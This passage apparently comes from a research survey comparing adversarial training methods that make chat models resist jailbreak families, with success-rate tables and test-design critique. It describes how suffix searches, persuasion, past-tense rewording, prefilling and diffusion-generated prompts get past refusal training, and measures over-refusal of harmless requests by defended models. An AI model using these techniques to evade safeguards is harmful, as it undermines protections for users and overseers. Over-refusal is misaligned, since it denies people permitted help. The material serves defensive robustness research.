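| Prediction | Measurement | Result that would refute it | Image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off: the joint model resists each family less well than a specialist | Each family's success rate against the joint model and against its specialist | The joint model matches the specialists across families | Proof in a toy model; repeated measurement |
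| Cost: training compute rises with the number of families | Compute needed to bring every trained family below a fixed success rate | Compute stays flat as families are added | Repeated measurement, with partial exceptions |
| Coverage: held-out families still succeed, and the worst case lags far behind the average | Success rate of each family when training leaves it out | Every held-out family fails about as often as the trained ones | Repeated measurement; one benchmark for the size of the gap |
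| Combination: mixing two trained families beats the joint model | Success rate of the mixture and at-least-one rate of its two parts | Well-made mixtures do no better than their parts | Proof for some linear classifiers; measurements in two papers |
| False assurance: training on a weak attack defeats its search, not the harm | Success rates of the training attack and of a stronger attack from the same family | The stronger attack finds few additional successes | Repeated measurement, with a known cause |

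For the trade-off, write $\mathrm{ASR}_i(M)$ for the attack success rate of family $i$ against model $M$. The quantity to report is

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{ASR}_i(M_{\text{joint}}) - \mathrm{ASR}_i(M_i),$$

where $M_i$ is the specialist for that family. The prediction is that $\Delta_i$ is usually positive. The measured image losses are a better guide to its size than the proof, which needs attackers who push examples in both directions. Those losses were often around 5 points and sometimes close to zero, so a small language test could easily miss them. If a family succeeds on 10% of requests against the specialist and 15% against the joint model, a test with 40 requests has a margin of about 14 points on the difference. With 400 requests the margin is just under 5.

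The prediction about compute needs a fixed level of robustness, because a trainer can always save compute by accepting less robustness. For example, sampling one perturbation type per batch saved compute but failed on the more varied list of image attacks. The number of attack families is also a crude measure for language models, because the attacks differ so much in the compute they need. At the 20 minutes per attack that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GCG, a thousand suffixes take about 333 hours on one processor, while a thousand prompts built from existing role-play texts take almost no time. A test should therefore report the compute for each family separately.

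In the image studies, training against several attacks consistently gave partial protection against new ones. Language models trained against several kinds of jailbreak should therefore resist a held-out family better than undefended models do, but clearly worse than they resist the families in training. The size of the gap between average and worst case is much less certain, because the estimate comes from one benchmark, *MultiRobustBench*. In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless take the benchmark's highest worst-case score, 3.30, as a sign that no single model is likely to resist all current and future attacks. Rando and colleagues see a similar pattern in chat models, where newer models may be harder to attack on average but worst-case security has barely improved.

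The proof behind the combination prediction concerns an attacker who splits one budget between noise and rotation. Jailbreak families share no such budget, so a closer precedent is the test by Rowe and colleagues, where the attacker used both perturbations at full strength. The attacker's gain also depended on which perturbations were combined, and some jailbreaks do not combine at all, so one failed combination is weak evidence against the prediction. For example, when Jain and colleagues had another model paraphrase requests with GCG suffixes, the attack success rate against Vicuna fell from 79% to 5% because the paraphrase dropped the suffix.

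The comparison must also allow as many attempts with the mixture as with the separate attacks. Suppose role-play succeeds on 10 of 100 requests, translation on 8, and at least one of them on 14. An attacker who tries both makes two attempts per request, so the mixture supports the prediction only if two attempts with it succeed on clearly more than 14 requests.

False assurance has the best support in the image record, where two research groups traced it to threshold filters. A test for it in language models has to stay within one attack family, because a model trained on GCG suffixes that fails against persuasion was simply not trained on that kind of attack. If the model fails against suffixes found by a better search, its training only defeated GCG's search.

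The test problems of Carlini and colleagues suggest a way to check whether an automated attack can find jailbreaks that exist. Testers can collect successful jailbreaks of the trained model by hand or by brute force, then run the automated attack on the same requests. If the attack fails on most of them, its low success rate on other requests is little evidence that the model is robust.

### Requirements of a fair test

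If a joint model trains on five attack families for the same total time as a specialist, it spends about a fifth of that time on each. It could then do worse than the specialists because it had too little practice with each family. A second run should give the joint model as much training per family as each specialist had. If that closes the gap, the cause was too little training, and if it doesn't, the families probably conflict. The attacks also need equal budgets, which Jain and colleagues propose measuring in model evaluations, since text has no natural limit on the size of a change.

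Each specialist must be trained against the same strong attacks as the joint model so that it does well at its own task, which the $\ell_1$ specialist of Maini and colleagues did not.

Testers should choose the held-out family before training begins, and nobody should use it to pick settings. Its attacks must also use a different method from those in the training families, or the test will have the same problem as with perceptual training, whose "unforeseen" attacks lay mostly inside the training set. For commercial models, a published attack may not count as held out. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a workshop version of Rando and colleagues' paper, notes that developers often patch a model as soon as researchers report a new attack.

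Adaptive attacks matter even for defences with a mathematical guarantee. Schwinn and colleagues examined one that appeared a month after GCG. A second model checks every part of the input, and the system refuses if that model flags any part as a harmful instruction. The guarantee assumes that the attacker has to include such an instruction. Schwinn and colleagues made the instruction vague and searched for a suffix that supplied the harmful goal. The checking model flagged neither part, and the chat model began a harmful answer. They recommend stating exactly what the attacker may change, including how many tokens and where, and keeping these limits loose enough that a defence can't succeed just by being tailored to them.

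Over-refusal can make any of the predictions about robustness look right when it is wrong. A joint model that refuses every role-play and every request in a foreign language will resist those families of attack as well as the specialists do, and will also resist mixtures of them. Testers should therefore compare models that comply with the same share of harmless requests, including fiction, translation and long conversations, which are the harmless uses most like the attacks in training.

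## Language models trained against one kind of attack, 2023 to 2024

Researchers first got useful results from adversarial training of chat models by training against one kind of attack at a time. Their experiments show how far protection against one family of jailbreaks extends to others, and how much compute that protection takes. They cannot show whether jailbreak families interfere with one another in training. The models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and newer methods have replaced most of the training methods used.

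### Two weaknesses of refusal training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but they also penalise it for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can exploit this by adding a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin, so that a model that follows it has already started to comply with the harmful request.

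They called the other weakness mismatched generalization. A model learns many languages, formats and styles from its pretraining text, but its safety training covers far fewer, so it can understand a harmful request in a form that its refusal examples never included. Each such form is a possible held-out attack family, so the coverage prediction should apply to language models too.

In their tests, the most successful jailbreaks combined several simpler ones. This fits the combination prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the prediction is about models trained against each jailbreak in the combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines a case closer to the prediction and argues that techniques a model resists one at a time can still succeed when combined.

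### R2D2 and its pool of suffix attacks

Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model against GCG suffixes, each of which takes 20 minutes to compute. Their method, R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), uses eight suffixes in each of 500 updates, so computing them all from scratch would take about 1,330 hours on one processor. They instead kept a pool of suffixes and improved them a little at a time, a shortcut borrowed from fast adversarial training of image classifiers.

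1. Fill the pool with 180 attack prompts. Pair each with the opening words of a harmful answer, which the attack tries to make the model produce.
2. For each update, draw eight prompts at random and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Train the model on these prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

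The training loss has three terms:

$$L = -\log\left(1-p_{\text{harm}}\right) - \log p_{\text{refusal}} + L_{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the probability the model gives the harmful opening, $p_{\text{refusal}}$ is the probability of a fixed refusal sentence, and $L_{\text{chat}}$ is the usual loss on ordinary conversations. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first term falls from 2.3 to 0.1.

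The run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours, which is about a tenth of the processor time estimated for fresh attacks. Each place in the pool was sampled about 22 times, so it received about 110 GCG steps in total.

The table gives attack success rates on the 400 text requests in *HarmBench*. The fourth column covers only the 200 standard requests, which need no accompanying document and don't ask for copyrighted text. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them by repeated variation and selection.

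| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | R2D2, standard requests | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 32.9% | 24.3% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 76.5% | 9.3% |

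GCG succeeded 92% less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr-7B, and handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 79% less often. Persuasion succeeded only 26% less often, and TAP only 9%. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that the gains were smallest for attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training may need several diverse attacks. The success rates for persuasion and handwritten jailbreaks are averages over several prompts per request, so an attacker who tried every prompt would succeed more often.

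Mazeika and colleagues call the comparison with Zephyr-7B inexact. Both models are built on Mistral-7B, but Zephyr-7B had an extra stage of training on preferred answers. A larger problem is that Zephyr-7B's developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, and it answered most of them without any jailbreak. Some of R2D2's advantage must therefore come from learning to refuse at all. A fair control would have had the same refusal training without the suffixes.

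The sixteen attack methods had an average success rate of about 19% against R2D2, compared with 63% against Zephyr-7B. But seven of the sixteen search for suffixes, the kind of attack used in R2D2's training. The average against R2D2 was below 3% for those seven and about 31% for the other nine.

Llama-2-7B-chat, which its developers had trained through several rounds of attacks by people, was much weaker than R2D2 against GCG but much stronger against every other attack in the table. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the training attacks alone, but their results show that one model can be stronger than another against one family of jailbreaks and weaker against most others.

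### What R2D2 had learned to refuse

GCG and handwritten jailbreaks usually add text around an unchanged request, while PAIR, TAP and persuasion reword it. R2D2 did much better against the attacks that keep the wording, possibly because it had learned to react to the form of the requests in its training data.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this explanation. Harmful requests in the usual datasets are mostly commands. R2D2 refused even "Tell me a story" but answered the same request phrased as a polite question. It carried out 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, while Zephyr-7B carried out all of them.

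They also rewrote harmful commands as polite requests. The requests succeeded on 12.5% of attempts against R2D2 and 52.5% against Zephyr-7B, so R2D2 had learned to refuse more than just commands. The 12.5% may be too low, because the automatic judge classed some harmful answers as safe.

Xhonneux and colleagues also explain why R2D2's MMLU score didn't reflect its over-refusal. Evaluators usually run safety tests with the formatting that marks a conversation, but run MMLU without it. With the formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr-7B refused none. On MT-Bench, which uses the formatting, R2D2 scored 6.0 and Zephyr-7B scored 7.34, although Zephyr-7B's extra training accounts for some of that gap.

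### Continuous attacks on word vectors

GCG uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to try, but the gradient predicts a swap's effect poorly because replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore tests 512 candidate swaps at every step. Computing the gradient takes one more forward pass and one backward pass, so five steps take $5 \times 513 = 2{,}565$ forward passes and 5 backward passes.

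Xhonneux and colleagues instead use continuous attacks on the tokens' vectors, called embeddings. With $\hat y$ as the harmful answer, each step is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta\left(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t}\right), \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon \text{ for every token } i.$$

The attack can now follow the gradient directly instead of testing candidates. Ten steps take 20 passes through the model (10 forward and 10 backward), compared with 2,570 for GCG. For Mistral-7B, the attack can move each vector by at most 5% of the average length of an embedding.

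They built two training methods on this attack. CAT uses nearly the same three-part loss as R2D2, with seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy $f_0$ from before training and measures how far the refusal $y$ has gained on the harmful answer:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}, \qquad L = \left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

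With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, where the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is about 7.4 times what it was before training. The loss rises again for larger $h$, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

The compute figures in the paper are as follows.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes for one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
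| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes for the whole training | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

By this count, R2D2 needed about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT. But the count assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight. With their figures, the same formula gives R2D2 about 10.5 million passes, 19 times CAPO's total and 45 times CAT's. The reduction in passes per attack is not in doubt, but the reduction over the whole training could be much smaller than 300-fold or 700-fold.

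### Transfer from vectors to text

The next table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after continuous training. None of the models trained on any of these text attacks.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
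| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |

Every model gained protection against GCG and AutoDAN. Protection against PAIR ranged from complete to none, even between two training methods used on the same model. PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests against R2D2 according to the paper's table and 40% according to its text, so most of the continuously trained models resisted PAIR at least as well as R2D2 did.

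An attack that fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance still succeeded on 17.5% of requests to Phi-3-mini with CAPO, down from 85%, so the claim that the model is completely robust needs qualification.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the control without attacks. The same preference training on unperturbed requests lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma-2B and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, so the gain came from the perturbations. Training with a single attack step per example cut GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B by 62.5 points, so training might take even less compute than the table suggests.

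They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG, and propose testing with continuous attacks instead of GCG. The evidence for this substitution is thin, because all the models were versions of Gemma-2B and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points. The PAIR results for Mistral-7B also show that another family of attacks can succeed often against a model even when GCG rarely does.

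Some of these models still refused too many harmless requests. Phi-3-mini carried out 97.5% of the 40 harmless commands before training, 90% after CAPO and 65% after CAT. Zephyr-7B refused none of the 5,700 MMLU questions before CAT and 217 after it, compared with 308 for R2D2.

### Attacks on hidden layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the model. They split the network into a first part $f$, which turns text into internal activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. Their attacker changes the activations in between:

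$$\min_{\delta} L\left(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\right), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon.$$

A model's later layers represent a request more abstractly than its words do, and Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that training against attacks on those layers would remove the harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They attacked four layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the attack at each layer, and combined these attacks with the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues.

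The results for Llama-3-8B are below. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A many-shot attack puts many examples of compliance before the request. AutoPrompt is an older suffix search similar to GCG.

| Attack | Original chat model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
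| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, refusal training without attacks produced most of the improvement, except against PAIR, whose success rate rose. By contrast, training without attacks barely helped in the control experiment by Xhonneux and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different model, a different loss and more varied refusals, so how much training on attacks helps seems to depend on how good the ordinary refusal training is.

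The combined method had little effect on ordinary use. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true attack success rates may be lower than those in the table, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the counted successes were false alarms. However, they were still able to jailbreak the model by hand.

The difference in compute between R2D2 and their method depends on the measure used. On Llama-2-7B-chat, R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many processor-hours. Counting passes ignores parallel computation. GCG can test its 512 candidates at the same time, whereas the steps of a continuous attack must run one after another.

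Continuous training is still in use in 2026, in newer forms. *MixAT* added text attacks to it in 2025. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why training on perturbed vectors helps against typed jailbreaks. For a simplified linear model, it proves a bound on the error under input attacks that falls as the embedding perturbations allowed in training grow. It also adds a new penalty to CAT and tests the modified method on six language models and six jailbreaks.

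*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still justifies working with embeddings on the grounds that discrete attacks take a lot of compute. Training on short suffixes may be another way to reduce that compute. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 analysis by Fu and colleagues found that training on suffixes of one length also protects against much longer ones, up to a length that grows with the square of the training length.

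### Requests in the past tense

A much simpler change of wording, which required no search for suffixes, also defeated refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded harmful requests as questions about the past, and models that refused the originals often answered the new versions.

They think the main reason is that the refusal examples contained hardly any requests in the past tense. Adding such examples to fine-tuning closed the gap, but also increased refusals of harmless requests. Llama-3 was already fairly robust when its system prompt encouraged refusal. The models could therefore detect that these requests were harmful, but their training had not taught them to refuse requests phrased in the past tense.

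Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point out that refusal training carries over between languages and to some encodings of text. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. If so, distance between prompts inside the model is a better predictor of which jailbreaks a defence will cover than distance between their texts. Perceptual training of image classifiers relied on a similar idea, and it also left gaps. For tense and language this is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring the distances first and the success rates afterwards.

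### Compute, coverage and false assurance

None of these experiments varied the number of jailbreak families in training, so the prediction that compute rises with each added family remains untested. They do weaken one reason to expect that increase. Image trainers usually ran a separate attack for every perturbation type, whereas training language models against one embedding attack reduced the success of suffix attacks, AutoDAN and sometimes PAIR. But PAIR's 77.5% success rate against Mistral-7B shows that this training doesn't cover every family. The remaining families would need their own training examples, which would add compute. The amount could be small, as with past-tense rewording, or large, as with GCG.

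R2D2 clearly supports the coverage prediction. On standard requests, GCG never succeeded against it, while TAP succeeded on 76.5%. The past-tense result also supports the prediction, since protection appeared only once the training data included past-tense requests. The strongest evidence against it is the Llama-3-8B model of Sheshadri and colleagues, which kept the success rates of six attacks below 7% without training on any of them. But the original model already resisted PAIR well, and jailbreaks found by hand show that some held-out methods still worked. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report a success rate for these jailbreaks, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

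The evidence on false assurance is inconclusive. Six other suffix searches did no better than GCG against R2D2. But Mazeika and colleagues had chosen GCG because it was the most effective attack on robust models, so they had no stronger search to try. R2D2's loss also penalises the exact opening words that GCG tries to make the model produce. A suffix search that aims for a different opening would show whether the model resists harmful suffixes in general or only GCG's objective.

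Xhonneux and colleagues checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the embedding attack. The unlimited attack broke every model, so the gradients were still useful to an attacker and masking is unlikely to explain the robustness within the limit. They also ran a published adaptive attack, which succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none after CAT or CAPO. However, they used the attack's published commands, and an attacker who redesigned it for CAT might do better.

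## Language models trained against several jailbreak families, 2024 to 2026

R2D2 and CAT each trained a model against one kind of attack, and both models remained vulnerable to persuasion or automated rewriting. *MixAT* combines persuasive rewrites of harmful requests with continuous attacks on word vectors during training. It also includes models trained on each kind alone, so the combined model can be compared with specialists, a comparison that image researchers relied on.

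### Persuasive rewrites and continuous attacks in one model

The rewrites come from PAP, the persuasion attack, which has 40 strategies. For each batch, training runs as follows.

1. With probability $\alpha$ (normally 0.5), replace the harmful requests with persuasive rewrites. Otherwise keep the plain requests.
2. Run a continuous attack on the vectors of whichever text the first step chose.
3. Update the model with the same kind of three-part loss as in R2D2 and CAT.

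If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewrites of a request $x$, the set of allowed attacks is

$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

A continuous attack can move only a short distance from its starting text, so starting from a rewritten request lets it reach vectors it could not reach from the plain one.

In a variant called DualAT, each batch contains either rewrites with no change to their vectors or plain requests under a continuous attack. This resembles training an image classifier by drawing one perturbation type per batch, while MixAT resembles Rowe and colleagues' training on noise and rotation applied together.

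*MixAT* compared its method with DualAT on Zephyr-7B at nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The test used seven attack methods, counting the plain request as one, on 40 harmful requests. Averaged over the nine values, at least one method succeeded on 13.9% of requests against MixAT and 37.8% against DualAT. MixAT did better at eight of the nine values. PAIR accounts for much of the gap. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it succeeded on 60% of requests against DualAT and 2.5% against MixAT, although neither model had trained on it. Combining attacks in training helped much more here than it had for images, where it left union robustness about the same.

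The trainers also had to keep updating the attacks during training. When they instead generated all of them in advance against the original model, the at-least-one rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. This may be a problem for methods such as Rainbow Teaming, which generate a varied set of attack prompts before training starts. However, the continuous attacks in this experiment were also out of date, which may have caused most of the increase.

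### Success rates of single attacks and of any attack

The table shows attack success rates on Zephyr-7B. The last column is for a version of MixAT in which GCG suffixes make up 10% of the harmful training examples. The row for independent attacks shows what the at-least-one rate would be if the attacks succeeded independently of one another.

| Attack | Continuous only | Persuasion only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
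|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 30% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 25% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 12.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 2.5% | 57.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average | 16.8% | 22.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| If attacks were independent | 76.5% | 87.9% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
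| At least one | 75% | 77.5% | 15% | 7.5% |

The two models trained on one kind of attack failed in opposite ways. Continuous training left persuasion and automated rewriting, and persuasion training left suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks. An attacker free to choose could break either model on about three quarters of the requests. MixAT reduced that to 15%, or six requests. (The paper's text gives 12.5%, which matches the rate without handwritten jailbreaks.)

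The two noise attacks on Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 model mostly succeeded on the same images, but jailbreaks overlapped much less. For the model trained on continuous attacks alone, the share of requests broken by at least one jailbreak was almost what it would be if the jailbreaks succeeded independently. On the MixAT model, GCG broke five requests and handwritten jailbreaks broke two, with only one request broken by both. Average success rates are therefore a worse guide to security for chat models than average accuracy was for image classifiers.

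Chance explains part of the difference, because jailbreak searches are random and a second run can succeed where the first failed. In three runs of the same attacks on the published CAT model, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the requests, and the at-least-one rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. MixAT's at-least-one rate varied less, from 12.5% to 17.5%. A larger test on 240 requests left out GCG, which would have taken six days per model. In that test, CAT's at-least-one rate was 56.2%. The best single attack succeeded on 38.3% of requests, and the at-least-one rate would have been about 70% if the attacks had succeeded independently, so the attacks overlapped, but far from completely.

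The larger test also shows that zero successes on 40 requests is weak evidence of robustness. None of its five attack methods had succeeded against MixAT on the first 40 requests, but at least one worked on 6.7% of the 240.

The abstract puts MixAT's at-least-one rate below 20%, but the rate was higher on some other models. It was 7.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, 12.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Qwen2.5-14B, but 25% for Llama-3-8B and 52.5% for Mistral-7B. All these models ran in a compressed 4-bit form. Training and testing Zephyr-7B without compression raised MixAT's rate from 15% to 22.5% and CAT's from 67.5% to 90%.

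The success rates for PAIR and TAP need outside confirmation. In *MixAT*, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests against R2D2 and TAP on 15%, while Mazeika and colleagues had measured 57.5% and 76.5%. On a second set of 40 requests, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 87.5% of the time. Either attack can therefore look weak or strong depending on the requests and how testers run it.

### A held-out attack that broke the earlier defences

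Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested the published Llama-3-8B model trained with MixAT and GCG on 100 requests. GCG succeeded on 4% of them and PAIR on 3%. Best-of-N, which tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of each request, succeeded on 2%, but Inpainting succeeded on 77%.

Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Given the beginning of a harmful answer, it can generate many different requests that might have come before it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can only go from a request to an answer.

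Hu and colleagues explain the failure by separating two sources of error. The first is a poor search for the most harmful change near each training example, and continuous attacks largely fix it. The second is a training set that leaves out common ways of asking, such as the past tense or another language, and a better search around the examples does not fix that. Hu and colleagues call a prompt "data-specific" if it suits a harmful answer in natural text, and "model-specific" if it exploits one model's quirks.

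Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses the diffusion model to widen the training set.

1. For each harmful request in the training set, fix the beginning of the harmful answer and sample 1,000 prompts that could lead to it.
2. Try every prompt on the model to be defended and keep the 16 that work best. This gives 1,600 prompts in all.
3. Run continuous adversarial training on these prompts.

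They also prove a bound. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's average worst-case loss over natural prompts for harmful answers, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\left|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}\right|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the two sets of prompts differ for the same answer, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The proof rests on a standard fact: the average of such a loss can change by at most $2M$ times the distance between two distributions. For $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two losses differ by at most 1.

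The bound provides little information about the trained models. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because the true distribution of prompts is unknown. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts also changes the distribution, so the bound does not apply to the prompts the method trains on.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

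| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | At least one | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

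DAT more than halved the best earlier at-least-one rate, and on Qwen2.5-14B it cut the rate from 75% to 18%. But Inpainting was held out only for the other methods, because DAT had trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. Against the other four attacks on Llama-3-8B, DAT did no better overall than MixAT with GCG. Hu and colleagues give past-tense and translated requests as their leading examples of poor coverage but report no test on either, so DAT's benefit there is unknown.

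One suggested explanation for MixAT's failure against Inpainting is that it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. That explanation fits poorly, since GCG examples made up only 10% of the training mix. Another 45% were persuasive rewrites, which are ordinary prose and do not exploit the quirks of one model.

Their ablations better support the value of varied prompts. Raising the number of prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. The prompts' effectiveness also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective prompts left the rate at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one.

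This test supports the coverage prediction. MixAT with GCG had an at-least-one rate of 15% on Llama-3-8B in its own paper and 77% when the list of attacks included Inpainting. The requests and the judge also changed, but no other attack in the second test succeeded on more than 4% of requests. The average over the five attacks was 17.4%, far below the worst case, and *MultiRobustBench* also found a large gap. However, the model resisted Best-of-N almost completely without training on it. A held-out family can fail nearly every time or succeed on most requests, and the results so far provide no reliable way to predict which will happen.

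### Training on plain requests alone

The strongest evidence against the image pattern comes from a defence that changes very little of the model. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, leave all the weights as they are and adjust the output of 20% of the attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from one word to another. For each word of the prompt, the method multiplies a chosen head's output by

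$$\exp\!\left[\lambda\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right],$$

where $\tilde q$ is the head's query vector for that word (what the head is looking for), $d$ is its length, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. With $\lambda = \log 5$, the factor can range from one fifth to five. Training also chooses which heads to adjust.

The training set has only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The training targets are refusals for the harmful prompts and the model's usual answers for the harmless ones. The method does not attack the model during training, so it is not adversarial training in the usual sense. But Obidov and colleagues varied the source of the harmful prompts and tested each version on nine kinds of attack. The figures are averages over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

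| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three, in equal parts | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on three families did no better than training on one. The difference between training on plain requests and training on all three families was about 15 prompts out of more than 10,000. Training also protected models against families it had left out. After training on handwritten jailbreaks alone, the models rejected 98.5% of PAIR attacks. Image classifiers trained only on unaltered pictures gained no comparable protection, but the chat models' developers had already taught them to refuse, so the new training only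 had to strengthen that behavior.

The nine attacks are less varied than their number suggests. Six are automated searches for strings of tokens, and none uses translation or several turns of conversation. Obidov and colleagues also seem to have made the attacks once, against the original models, and reused them. They describe a separate test in which they ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended model, and the scores for undefended models are identical in both tests.

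Fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *MixAT*, PAIR prompts made for the undefended Zephyr-7B succeeded on 15% of requests against a CAT model, while PAIR prompts made for the CAT model itself succeeded on 55%. TAP's success rate rose from 7.5% to 27.5% in the same comparison.

Obidov and colleagues ran the adaptive test on the models trained only on plain requests. The success rates below are averages over the five models.

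| Attack | Original models | Defended, fixed attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

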